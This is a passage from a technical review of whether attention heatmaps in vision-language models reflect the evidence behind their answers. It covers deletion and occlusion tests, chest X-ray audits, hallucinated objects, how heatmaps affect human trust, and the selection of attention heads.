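| Attention, layer 15 | 0.380 | 0.432 | 0.409 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 0.490 | 0.456 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 0.475 | 0.543 |
| Random map | 0.486 | 0.493 | 0.497 |

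(TAM needs a generated word to explain, so the model named the object first.)

At layer 15 on RefCOCOg, a random cell had a 62% chance of being brighter than the cell the model pointed to, which is an AUC of 0.38. *AnswerMap* attributes this to visual sinks. Sinks can explain why the map's centre of mass barely moves from one description to the next, but they can't explain much of the low AUC, because the AUC depends only on how the cells rank by brightness. If five of 200 cells are sinks, they lower the AUC by at most 0.025. For the AUC to fall to 0.38, the cell the model pointed to must also receive less attention than most ordinary cells.

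The bias towards corners and borders that Berger and colleagues measured may contribute, since the described objects tend to be near the centre of the image. The centre point lies inside the object in 40.5% of the RefCOCOg examples, compared with 24.8% for a random point.

The choice of layer is also puzzling. The paper calls layer 15 the best of the model's 36 layers, based on a sweep over 200 of the RefCOCOg examples, yet its AUC is lower than the last layer's on all three datasets. Layer 15 does better on the correlation between the map's centre of mass and the model's point (0.22, compared with −0.04 for the last layer), so the sweep probably used that measure. Some other layer may well have a higher AUC than either, so a score of 0.38 doesn't show that every layer fails.

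This test also measures localization more than faithfulness. Qwen3-VL-4B's points fell inside the correct box in 94.5% of the RefCOCOg examples, so agreeing with the model's points is nearly the same as finding the object. A model could use an object to answer a question even if that object does not rank highly in one layer's attention.

The result doesn't hold for the next larger model either, Qwen3-VL-8B, where attention at the chosen layer had an AUC of 0.634, well above chance.

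*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows that even the plain average of attention over all heads lands on the described object in every RefCOCO example it displays. Displayed examples can't establish a success rate. The model was also about to write the coordinates of a box, which requires a precise location, and attention to the object may be strongest at that point.

### What happens when the marked regions disappear?

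*AnswerMap* ran its deletion test, which greys out a map's eight brightest cells, on 400 questions from TextVQA and 800 from GQA, again with Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed. The last column leaves out questions with a yes-or-no answer.

| Map | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 53.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| Patch-by-patch occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
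| Chefer relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| TAM | 33.2% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| Attention, layer 15 | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Random cells that no map selected | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

On TextVQA, greying out the cells with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as greying out random cells. Blurring the cells instead gave almost the same figures (19.3% for the cells with the most attention and 8.7% for random cells), so the grey squares don't explain the effect. The attention map therefore contained information about which regions the answers depended on.

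On GQA, attention was no better than random selection at finding cells whose removal changed the answer. The 1.5-point gap in favour of random cells is small enough to be chance. Questions that need no particular region don't fully explain the failure, because Chefer relevancy found cells that attention alone missed, and removing them changed 17.1% of the answers.

Mean attention over all layers might do better or worse than these single-layer maps. Other evidence suggests that attended regions do matter. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues found in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026) that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

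### A module trained to find the evidence

The most favourable result for attention comes from *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026), which added a small, dedicated cross-attention module called a "visual grounder" to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model generates text about something to check in the image, the grounder uses that text to attend to the image and produces 32 vectors, which are inserted into the model's sequence. The heatmap shows the grounder's attention.

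Zhu and colleagues masked the regions with the most attention and compared the result with masking the same number of random regions.

| Regions masked | Accuracy on V\* | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | |
| Random | 77.7% | −6.1 points |
| Most attended by the grounder | 36.5% | −47.3 points |

This is strong evidence that the grounder found regions the model needed. V\* questions are multiple-choice, so 36.5% may be little better than guessing.

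The size of the gap partly reflects the benchmark. The questions in V\* are about small objects in large images, so random masks will usually miss the object, while masking the regions highlighted by any map that finds it should cause a large drop. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many regions they masked, so the drop is hard to compare with other deletion results.

The result also provides little evidence about ordinary mean attention maps. Training rewarded the grounder for matching its attention to a map from a separate image-text model when the final answer was correct. The decoder's own attention is not trained this way. In the Qwen3-VL-8B maps that Zhang and colleagues made for V\*, the brightest token was never on the object until they edited the sinks' keys. So cross-attention can produce a faithful map on these questions, but the usual average over heads without this training may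 not.

### The same weights, with the values included

*Saliency-R1* compares maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 images each from COCO Caption, OpenPSG and GranDf. The scores below are for the top 30% of pixels and use the rescaled likelihood described earlier, multiplied by 100. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Map | COCO, deletion | COCO, insertion | OpenPSG, deletion | OpenPSG, insertion | GranDf, deletion | GranDf, insertion |
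|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 | 68.7 | 10.6 | 66.6 | 15.9 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 | 59.3 | 24.4 | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 | 76.6 | 16.1 | 74.1 | 23.0 |
| TAM | 73.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 30.9 | 66.9 | 36.9 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 | 58.5 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 30.4 |
| Direct contributions | 50.3 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 49.2 | 36.6 |

Raw attention scores better than Grad-CAM on deletion in all three datasets but worse on insertion. Removing the regions with the most attention degrades the response more than removing the regions Grad-CAM ranks highest, but showing the model only the high-attention regions supports the response less than showing it only Grad-CAM's.

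The last row is the method that *Saliency-R1* introduces, and it's the most informative comparison for understanding what raw attention lacks. It extends the "weight × push" calculation from the three-patch example to every head and layer:

$$c_p = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\alpha_p^{\ell,h}\,\left(x_p^{\ell-1}W_V^{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}\right)\cdot e_w$$

Here $\alpha_p^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight on image token $p$, and $x_p^{\ell-1}$ is that token's vector before layer $\ell$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the vector into what the head adds to the reading position, and $e_w$ converts that addition into a score for the word $w$. The formula omits normalization. The method then sets negative contributions to zero. It needs no gradients or extra runs of the model.

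On COCO captions, this lowered the deletion score from 73.5 to 50.3. The attention weights come from the same model, so much of the improvement probably comes from taking the values into account. The result directly supports, in a current VLM, the objection that a weight alone doesn't measure a contribution.

The formula still leaves out image information that reaches a word through other text tokens. *Saliency-R1* justifies the omission by citing earlier findings that indirect contributions are minor. That may be reasonable for captions that name objects, since Salazar and colleagues found that object naming normally uses the direct route. It's doubtful for questions about where things are, because answering them relied on the text tokens in those experiments.

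Rollout's scores are harder to interpret. When only 5% of the pixels were removed, rollout scored slightly worse than raw attention on every dataset. At 30%, it scored much better on both tests. One possible reason is that rollout scatters its highest values across the image. Removing scattered patches damages every object a little, and restoring them reveals the whole scene in outline, so a map could do well at 30% without identifying the most important regions. The comparison doesn't include a random map, which would test this explanation and show how much better than chance raw attention scored, if at all.

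### How good is the strip map?

The strip map did best in both of the *AnswerMap* tests, and it doesn't use attention at all. For each strip, the method takes the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, and converts them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for patch-by-patch occlusion. The method needs only the probabilities of two words, so it also works on closed models through an API. The paper includes examples from GPT-6-sol.

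Narrower strips don't necessarily produce a better map. On 296 RefCOCOg examples, agreement with the model's pointing was highest for a 6 × 6 grid and mostly disappeared at 40 × 40, presumably because the strips showed too little of any object. Multiplying a 3 × 3 map by a 5 × 5 map also takes 16 runs, and it raised the AUC on RefCOCOg from 0.824 to 0.853.

*AnswerMap* argues that the image must determine the map, because the question is the same for every strip and only the pixels differ. Its controls support this. A blank image produced a flat map, and a map made from a different photograph had no useful relation to the original point.

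But this guarantee applies only to the map, not to the answer it is supposed to explain. A model that answers "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow can still recognize a banana in a strip, so the strip map would highlight the banana even though the answer didn't depend on it. In the paper's own results, the highest value on a map didn't predict whether the answer had needed the image (AUC 0.49).

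The strip map's lead over occlusion is also small in other models. In the TextVQA deletion test, the strip map changed 51.1% of answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, and occlusion changed 50.3%. The corresponding figures were 45.8% and 45.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and 50.4% and 50.0% for InternVL3.5-8B. The strip map clearly takes less computation, but these figures give little reason to consider it more faithful than occlusion.

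The heatmap's success as a cropping method is also little evidence of faithfulness. Giving Qwen3-VL-4B an enlarged crop of the highlighted region corrected 50% of its 42 wrong answers on TextVQA, while a random crop corrected 38%.

### Attention and occlusion on chest X-rays

The least favourable results come from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan made maps by averaging the attention from the last text token over heads and layers 10 to 20. They compared these maps with occlusion, which covered the image patch by patch and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell.

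Their experiments included MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, and two versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when a question is rephrased. One version changed only layers 15 to 19, and the other changed all layers. The table shows results from PadChest, a set of X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. The results cover 474 images for the MedGemma models and 637 for the other two. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between attention and the effect of hiding each patch (occlusion). The other columns show the shares of attention and of the occlusion effect that lay inside the boxes.

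| Model | Correlation with occlusion | Attention inside boxes | Occlusion effect inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The negative correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are too small for a radiologist to find the important patches by looking where the map is dark. Attention gave almost no information about which patches mattered. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, another set of annotated X-rays, the three MedGemma models had slightly positive correlations of 0.053 to 0.061. Sadanandan and Behzadan reasonably take the change of sign as another reason not to trust the maps.

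LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is no more reassuring. Its answers hardly depended on the X-ray, so its attention was matching very small occlusion effects.

The methods that use gradients also correlated negatively with occlusion. When the comparison used the size of each occlusion effect and ignored its direction, the correlations for the original MedGemma were −0.263 for attention, −0.257 for rollout, −0.243 for attention × gradient and −0.276 for integrated gradients. These four different methods failed by almost the same amount, so the failures probably share a cause. The occlusion map may have some spatial pattern that none of them captures. The choice of fill doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since no fill produced a positive correlation.

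The occlusion results also show why a radiologist's box is a poor reference for faithfulness. In the original MedGemma, only 14.8% of the occlusion effect lay inside the boxes, so a perfectly faithful heatmap would put most of its brightness outside the annotated finding and look wrong to a doctor. In Qwen3-VL, 19.8% of the attention lay inside the boxes but only 3.1% of the occlusion effect did, so its heatmap made the model look better grounded than it was.

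### What did the control models pass?

Sadanandan and Behzadan used two chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, to check whether their tests could recognize a good heatmap. On 643 X-rays with radiologists' outlines, the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps matched the correct outlines significantly better than shuffled outlines. DenseNet121 also passed the insertion test, with an area under the curve of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for random maps.

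However, the study reports no correlation between the classifiers' heatmaps and occlusion effects. The controls show that the localization and insertion tests can detect a signal, but they don't validate the occlusion test behind the study's main finding. If patch-by-patch occlusion is too noisy on X-rays, even a good heatmap might have a correlation near zero.

The localization results don't separate the classifiers from the VLMs as cleanly as the study suggests, either. The highest point on DenseNet's map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, and 20.9% of the map's total value was inside. For raw attention in the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, these figures were 42.9% and 21.4%. For the original MedGemma, the highest point fell inside the outline in only 7.2% of cases.

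A further experiment shows that a poor heatmap doesn't always mean a poorly grounded model. CheXagent, a VLM specialized in chest X-rays, doesn't expose attention from text to image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared hiding the region a radiologist had boxed with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed region weakened the model's answer considerably more, so the model seems to use that region. It doesn't seem to do so on PadChest, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

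### X-rays where the important region is known

A way around the noise of single-patch occlusion is to test only cases in which a particular region is known to matter. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this with yes-or-no questions from three sets of annotated X-rays. They kept a question only if it met three conditions:

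- The model answered correctly.
- Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the annotated region.
- Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed everything outside that region.

This left 1,880 examples across six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families when the models answered directly. Xiong and colleagues turned each heatmap into boxes and compared these with the annotated region. The table shows precision, the share of the boxed area that lay inside the annotated region.

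| Map | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48.2% | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| Attention rollout | 12.7% | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.3% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 46.4% | 15.1% | 33.9% |
| Occlusion | 60.3% | 22.1% | 44.0% |

The gradient-weighted row provides an unintended baseline. Its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the annotated area in every dataset but had low precision, so they must have covered almost the entire image. Their precision is therefore close to the average share of the image that the annotated region occupies. Attention's precision was 1.2 to 1.4 times this baseline, and occlusion's was 1.5 to 2.9 times. Rollout did far worse.

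On a different measure, overlap with the annotated region (the shared area divided by the combined area), gradient-weighted attention scored 39.2% on ImaGenome, compared with 15.9% for attention and 22.2% for occlusion. Its whole-image boxes scored well because the annotated regions in that dataset are large, even though the method had not located them.

These results are more convincing than ordinary localization scores because the editing tests first established that the region mattered. They also soften the negative verdict on attention somewhat, since attention contained a little information about the evidence, though not enough for someone to rely on a single map. The filtering limits the conclusion to questions that a model answered correctly using the annotated region, where a heatmap should be most likely to highlight the evidence.

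Xiong and colleagues propose a method that hides whole anatomical regions, such as a lung or the outline of the heart, and measures how the model's response changes. Its overlap with the annotated region was 54.3% on ImaGenome, 14.9% on VinDr-CXR and 33.0% on PadChest-GR, the best result on each dataset. The method takes its candidate regions from ImaGenome's list of anatomical structures, so it probably benefits most on that dataset. The small gain on VinDr-CXR, where the annotated regions are much smaller, suggests that whole anatomical regions are too coarse for some findings.

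### Why do the results disagree?

The task partly explains why the results differ. In TextVQA, the answer is often on a single sign or label, and removing a few cells can destroy it. Hutchinson and colleagues got their favourable deletion result on charts, which resemble TextVQA in this respect. GQA questions are about objects and relations, so the evidence may cover a larger area or be spread over several places. Captions describe most of the image, which may be why rollout did well on captions in *Saliency-R1* and poorly on X-rays with one important region.

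How well attention matches the relevant part of an image also depends on the image's subject. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eight medical VLMs on about 28,000 questions about annotated medical images and the same number about everyday photographs. In most layers, attention matched the annotated regions less well on the medical images. The general-purpose LLaVA-1.5 also did worse on medical images, so the gap seems to come from the images more than from any one model's training. The study tested localization, but its results suggest that applying a finding from street scenes to X-rays, or the reverse, is risky.

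Models of the same family can also differ. The result was below chance for Qwen3-VL-4B and above chance for Qwen3-VL-8B. Sinks probably don't explain this difference, because Zhang and colleagues found strong sinks in both models. Sinks matter more for tests that use the brightest cells or the total attention in a box. For example, a deletion test that removes eight cells wastes some of those removals on sinks if sinks fill the top of the ranking.

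No single choice of layer resolves the disagreement. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers focus on small regions containing the evidence, even when the model then fails to use it. In Qwen3-VL-4B, however, the last layer's attention was close to chance at matching the model's pointing. "Deep" can cover many layers, and using only one of them can lead to a different conclusion from averaging them all. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured overlap with the boxes for nine groups of layers, and attention did poorly in every group, so the choice of layer can't explain every negative result.

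Redundancy, as in the banana and two-dog examples, can also make a good map fail a deletion test. Ky and colleagues found that their image and text tests agreed more on MMStar, whose questions require both the image and the text, than on RePOPE (rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.22). They ranked too few methods for either correlation to be statistically distinguishable from zero, but the higher agreement on MMStar fits this explanation.

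*AnswerMap* checked for redundancy by removing the whole image. Deleting only the strip map's top cells changed 57.4% of the TextVQA answers that had changed without the image, and 22.0% of those that had stayed the same. Evidently, removing part of an image can mislead a model that would have guessed correctly with no image.

The balance between necessary and redundant evidence may also vary between images. *AnswerMap* cites *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, as evidence that the faithfulness of attention depends on the input and that often no single attended region is necessary. An average over a benchmark would hide this variation, because a score slightly above random could mean that every map is slightly informative or that only some maps are faithful.

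## Does a sharp, well-placed heatmap mean that the answer is right?

A heatmap can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, as in the example of the dog and the pillow. When LLaVA-1.5-7B describes photographs, it sometimes mentions a bowl that isn't there, and its attention at that word falls on a round area that looks like ceramic. When that area is masked, the new description no longer mentions a bowl. The heatmap correctly showed which area the model had relied on, but the model had mistaken that area for a bowl.

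*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case in a study of 500 photographs that compares words for real objects with words for objects the model invented. In layers 20 to 27, the amount of attention to the image was similar for both kinds of word. When Wang and colleagues masked the patches with the most attention and ran the model again, about two thirds of the invented objects disappeared from its output. The rest remained, and attention moved to other regions. For example, the model may write "microwave" about a kitchen that has none, because kitchens usually have one. The bright region on that heatmap doesn't show a microwave, and it isn't the main reason the model wrote the word.

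People who use a heatmap to judge an answer tend to look for a sharp focus in the right place. Sharpness and placement need separate tests because attention can have either one without the other.

### Sharp attention

Mann and colleagues tested whether sharp attention predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, then counted the separate clusters of strongly attended patches. They also computed the spatial entropy,

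$$H = -\sum_n p_n \ln p_n$$

where $p_n$ is patch $n$'s share of the attention on the image. With four patches, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.59, and an even spread gives 1.39. Moving the 0.85 to a different patch doesn't change the result, so entropy measures sharpness and ignores placement.

On 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy. The 95% confidence intervals were within 0.05 of zero, so any linear relationship must be very weak.

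*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same project, describes a case in which the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" In another case, attention formed three clusters on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92%. About 15% of the wrong answers came with tightly focused attention on the relevant objects, and 22% of the correct answers came with scattered attention. Scattered attention is often appropriate, such as when the question is whether it's a rainy day.

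Sharpness therefore means different things for different types of question, and pooling the types could hide a relationship that exists for one of them. But sharpness predicted correctness no better on POPE alone, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The table compares sharpness with other predictors on POPE by their AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

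| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement across ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on one layer's vectors | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

To measure agreement, Mann and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times with some randomness and calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one. When all ten agreed, the answer was correct 90.8% of the time. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times the computation, and a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

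The classifier in the last row learned from examples of right and wrong answers. It was less impressive on VQAv2 and TextVQA, where the model's own probability predicted correctness better than the classifier did in three of six comparisons.

Attention does contain some information about correctness. A neural network trained on LLaVA's attention to all 576 patches in all 32 layers, 18,432 numbers per answer, reached an AUC of 0.725 in predicting whether the answer was right. An overlay that averages the layers loses most of that detail. The network may also have learned to recognize the kinds of question LLaVA often gets wrong, which would be little help in judging any particular answer. A classifier trained on eleven summary features of attention in the three models was right only 52% to 55% of the time.

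Attention may still matter despite these weak correlations. As mentioned earlier, masking the most attended patches lowered accuracy, though masking the same number of random patches would probably also have lowered it somewhat. But a model can depend on the patches it attends to and still misinterpret them, even when its attention is sharp.

### Does scattered attention reveal invented objects?

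Captions provide evidence that sharpness can be informative. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, compared real and invented objects in descriptions of 4,000 photographs by LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each object word, they kept the 10% of patches with the most attention, grouped adjacent ones, and discarded small groups to filter out sinks. Their dispersion score for a layer is

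$$D = (1-m)\,\hat{H}$$

where $m$ is the attention in the remaining groups and $\hat{H}$ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Invented objects tended to have higher scores. A simple classifier that used the scores from every layer detected them with an F1 score of 0.73 to 0.77. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), which uses a related measure, reports AUCs of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13B version.

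This partly conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that attention focuses on specific regions for both real and invented objects. They measured total attention but supported the claim about focus with example images. Nguyen and colleagues measured how spread out the attention was in thousands of images, so their evidence about focus is stronger.

The captions may also differ from the questions Mann and colleagues used. Naming an object in a caption implies that it is in the image, and an invented object has no patches to attract attention. On POPE, attention may scatter when the question asks about a chair that is not in the photograph, but then "No" is the right answer. Sharpness could therefore indicate whether an object is present but not whether the answer is correct.

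Sinks may explain some of the difference too. PaliGemma answered "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a dog with a clearly visible red collar, and the entropy of its attention was only 0.321, the same as for an even spread over 1.4 patches. Mann and colleagues report that the attention was on the dog, but a visual sink would produce an equally low entropy.

### Well-placed attention

*Seeing but Not Believing* tested whether attention falls on the right part of the image, using questions for which people had drawn boxes around the visual evidence. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, the evidence received much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one case, the model attended to the correct text but connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training data.

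Other studies also find that well-placed attention is a weak indicator of correctness. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* compares attention on the annotated region with attention on background areas of the same size, and the curves for correct and incorrect answers overlap. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) reports a weak positive rank correlation (0.28) between well-placed attention and caption quality after training designed to improve the attention. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a lower correlation.

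The findings on sharpness and placement are compatible, because a map that looks good for most answers can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its attention falls on the evidence for 90% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. If a user sees a well-placed map, the chance that the answer is correct is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.90}{0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.85} = 0.71$$

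The well-placed map raises the user's confidence by only one percentage point. A misplaced map would be more informative, lowering the chance of a correct answer to 61%, but few maps would be misplaced.

If attention finds the evidence even when the answer is wrong, pointing the model back to that evidence might help. *Seeing but Not Believing* tested this as follows:

1. Use 100 annotated examples to select the tenth of the layers whose attention best matches the evidence.
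2. Average the attention from those layers for a new question.
3. Replace any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with their average, then smooth the map.
4. Darken the image where the map is low, and ask the question again.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four sets of questions about text in documents and photographs.

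| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Model that supplied the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Same model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Same model |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Same model |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Same model |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
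| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

The average gain was 5.67 points. LLaVA gained the most, but it used a map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its gain doesn't show that it had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own maps still gained about 5.5 points on average.

Some of this gain may come from the prompt used with the highlighted image, which also limited the model to words from the picture. That limit could make exact matches more likely. Telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence in the original image raised the average by only 0.1 points, but that instruction didn't restrict the wording.

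The experiment shows that the maps were accurate enough to be useful. It is weaker support for the title's suggestion that the models perceived the evidence and then ignored it, because a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit.

### Did the model have the information?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested what the image tokens contain. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They then applied the model's vocabulary projection to the image tokens inside the object's box and checked how the correct answer ranked against the alternatives. For a red traffic light, for example, they checked whether "red" ranked above the other colours. They used a classifier that combined these ranks across layers to decide whether the tokens contained the correct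 answer.

They also built an attention baseline. For objects, they tested how well attention from the object's name in the question distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image. For attributes, they tested how well the attention from a word such as "yellow" to the object predicted whether the object was yellow. The table gives the AUCs.

| | Object's location | Colour | Material | Shape |
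|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, attention | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA, vocabulary ranks | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, attention | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, vocabulary ranks | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Attention was excellent at locating the object but much worse at identifying its attributes. A heatmap on a traffic light can show that the model found the light, but it gives little evidence of whether the model registered the colour as red.

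The image tokens usually did contain the answer. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the models had encoded both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the classifier, they added noise to the object and calculated a lower bound,

$$1 - \frac{p}{p_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $p$ is the share of errors in which the classifier finds no evidence in the original image, and $p_{\text{noise}}$ is that share after adding noise. If the shares were 16% and 64%, the bound would be 75%. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

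The bound assumes that the classifier fails to find evidence at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise obscures it. This assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour. The tokens for a fire engine might favour "red" even if the model hadn't encoded the colour in the photograph, and the classifier would then count evidence that wasn't there.

Finally, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text token to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifier found the evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis that the model often fails to use information it has. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even with more attention on the right object.

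### How heatmaps affect trust

Heatmaps that carry no information about the answer can still persuade people. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a model's predictions to help them judge whether texts were deceptive. Highlighting random words significantly increased their trust in those predictions. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports that faulty visual explanations didn't significantly reduce people's trust in a model that guessed ages from photographs, although the estimates of this effect were too imprecise to rule out a moderate reduction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* shows that an attacker can also alter the explanation maps of CLIP-type models, which match images with text, without changing the prediction.

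The broadest evidence comes from *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, more often had no effect, and in some studies made it worse. They also led people to assume that the AI was right and to agree with wrong predictions.

Heatmaps may instead make people more willing to expect mistakes from a model. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people tried to predict how a model would classify images. Heatmaps improved their predictions when the model was wrong and worsened them when it was right.

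Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of whether explanations improved performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Another review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reports that four of seven medical imaging studies associated explanations with greater trust. Greater trust is only desirable when the AI is right, and some studies don't test what happens when it's wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, for example, gave physicians only correct advice, so its favourable result can't show whether marks on an X-ray would help them reject a mistake.

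These experiments mostly used classifiers, and their explanations weren't averaged attention maps from VLMs. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) is a closer case. It evaluates a model built to explain its answers about documents by showing a heatmap for the question and a box around the answer. Participants could reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and they said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong.

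The task probably helped, because anyone who can read the text in the box can check the answer directly. People can do the same with a heatmap on a street sign, whether or not it reflects how the model computed its answer. Most patients can't do this with an X-ray, and in Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit of chest X-ray models, attention was a poor guide even to which patches had affected the answer.

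## Do selected heads, selected layers or contrasted prompts give a better map than the plain average?

A mean attention map for LLaVA-1.5-7B gives 1,024 heads equal weight, although most of them put little attention on the image. If a few heads reliably attend to the object in question, averaging them with the rest can hide their signal. Researchers have therefore made maps from selected heads or layers, or divided out the attention that any prompt would produce. These changes can greatly improve localization but don't always make a map more faithful.

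### A few heads find the object

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, describe LLaVA-1.5-7B's average map as sparse and noisy. (This is the team that named visual attention sinks.) Yet two heads in layer 14 consistently highlight whatever object the text describes. Their procedure for finding such heads uses no boxes:

1. Run the model on 1,000 images with descriptions from RefCOCO, and record each head's attention from the last text token to the image.
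2. Discard the first two layers, along with every head whose average total attention on the image is below a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B).
3. For each image and head, mark the patches with above-average attention and group adjacent ones into clusters.
4. Compute the spatial entropy of the clusters, and note the ten heads with the lowest values.
5. Rank the heads by how often they are among those ten.

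The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is cluster $i$'s share of the marked patches. A single cluster gives 0, and three clusters of equal size give 1.10.

Kang and colleagues smooth and add the maps of the top three heads, then draw a box around the bright region. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method scored 86.5% on RefCOCO's validation set, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to produce boxes, and 65.0% for the best earlier training-free method. A few heads therefore contain good spatial information.

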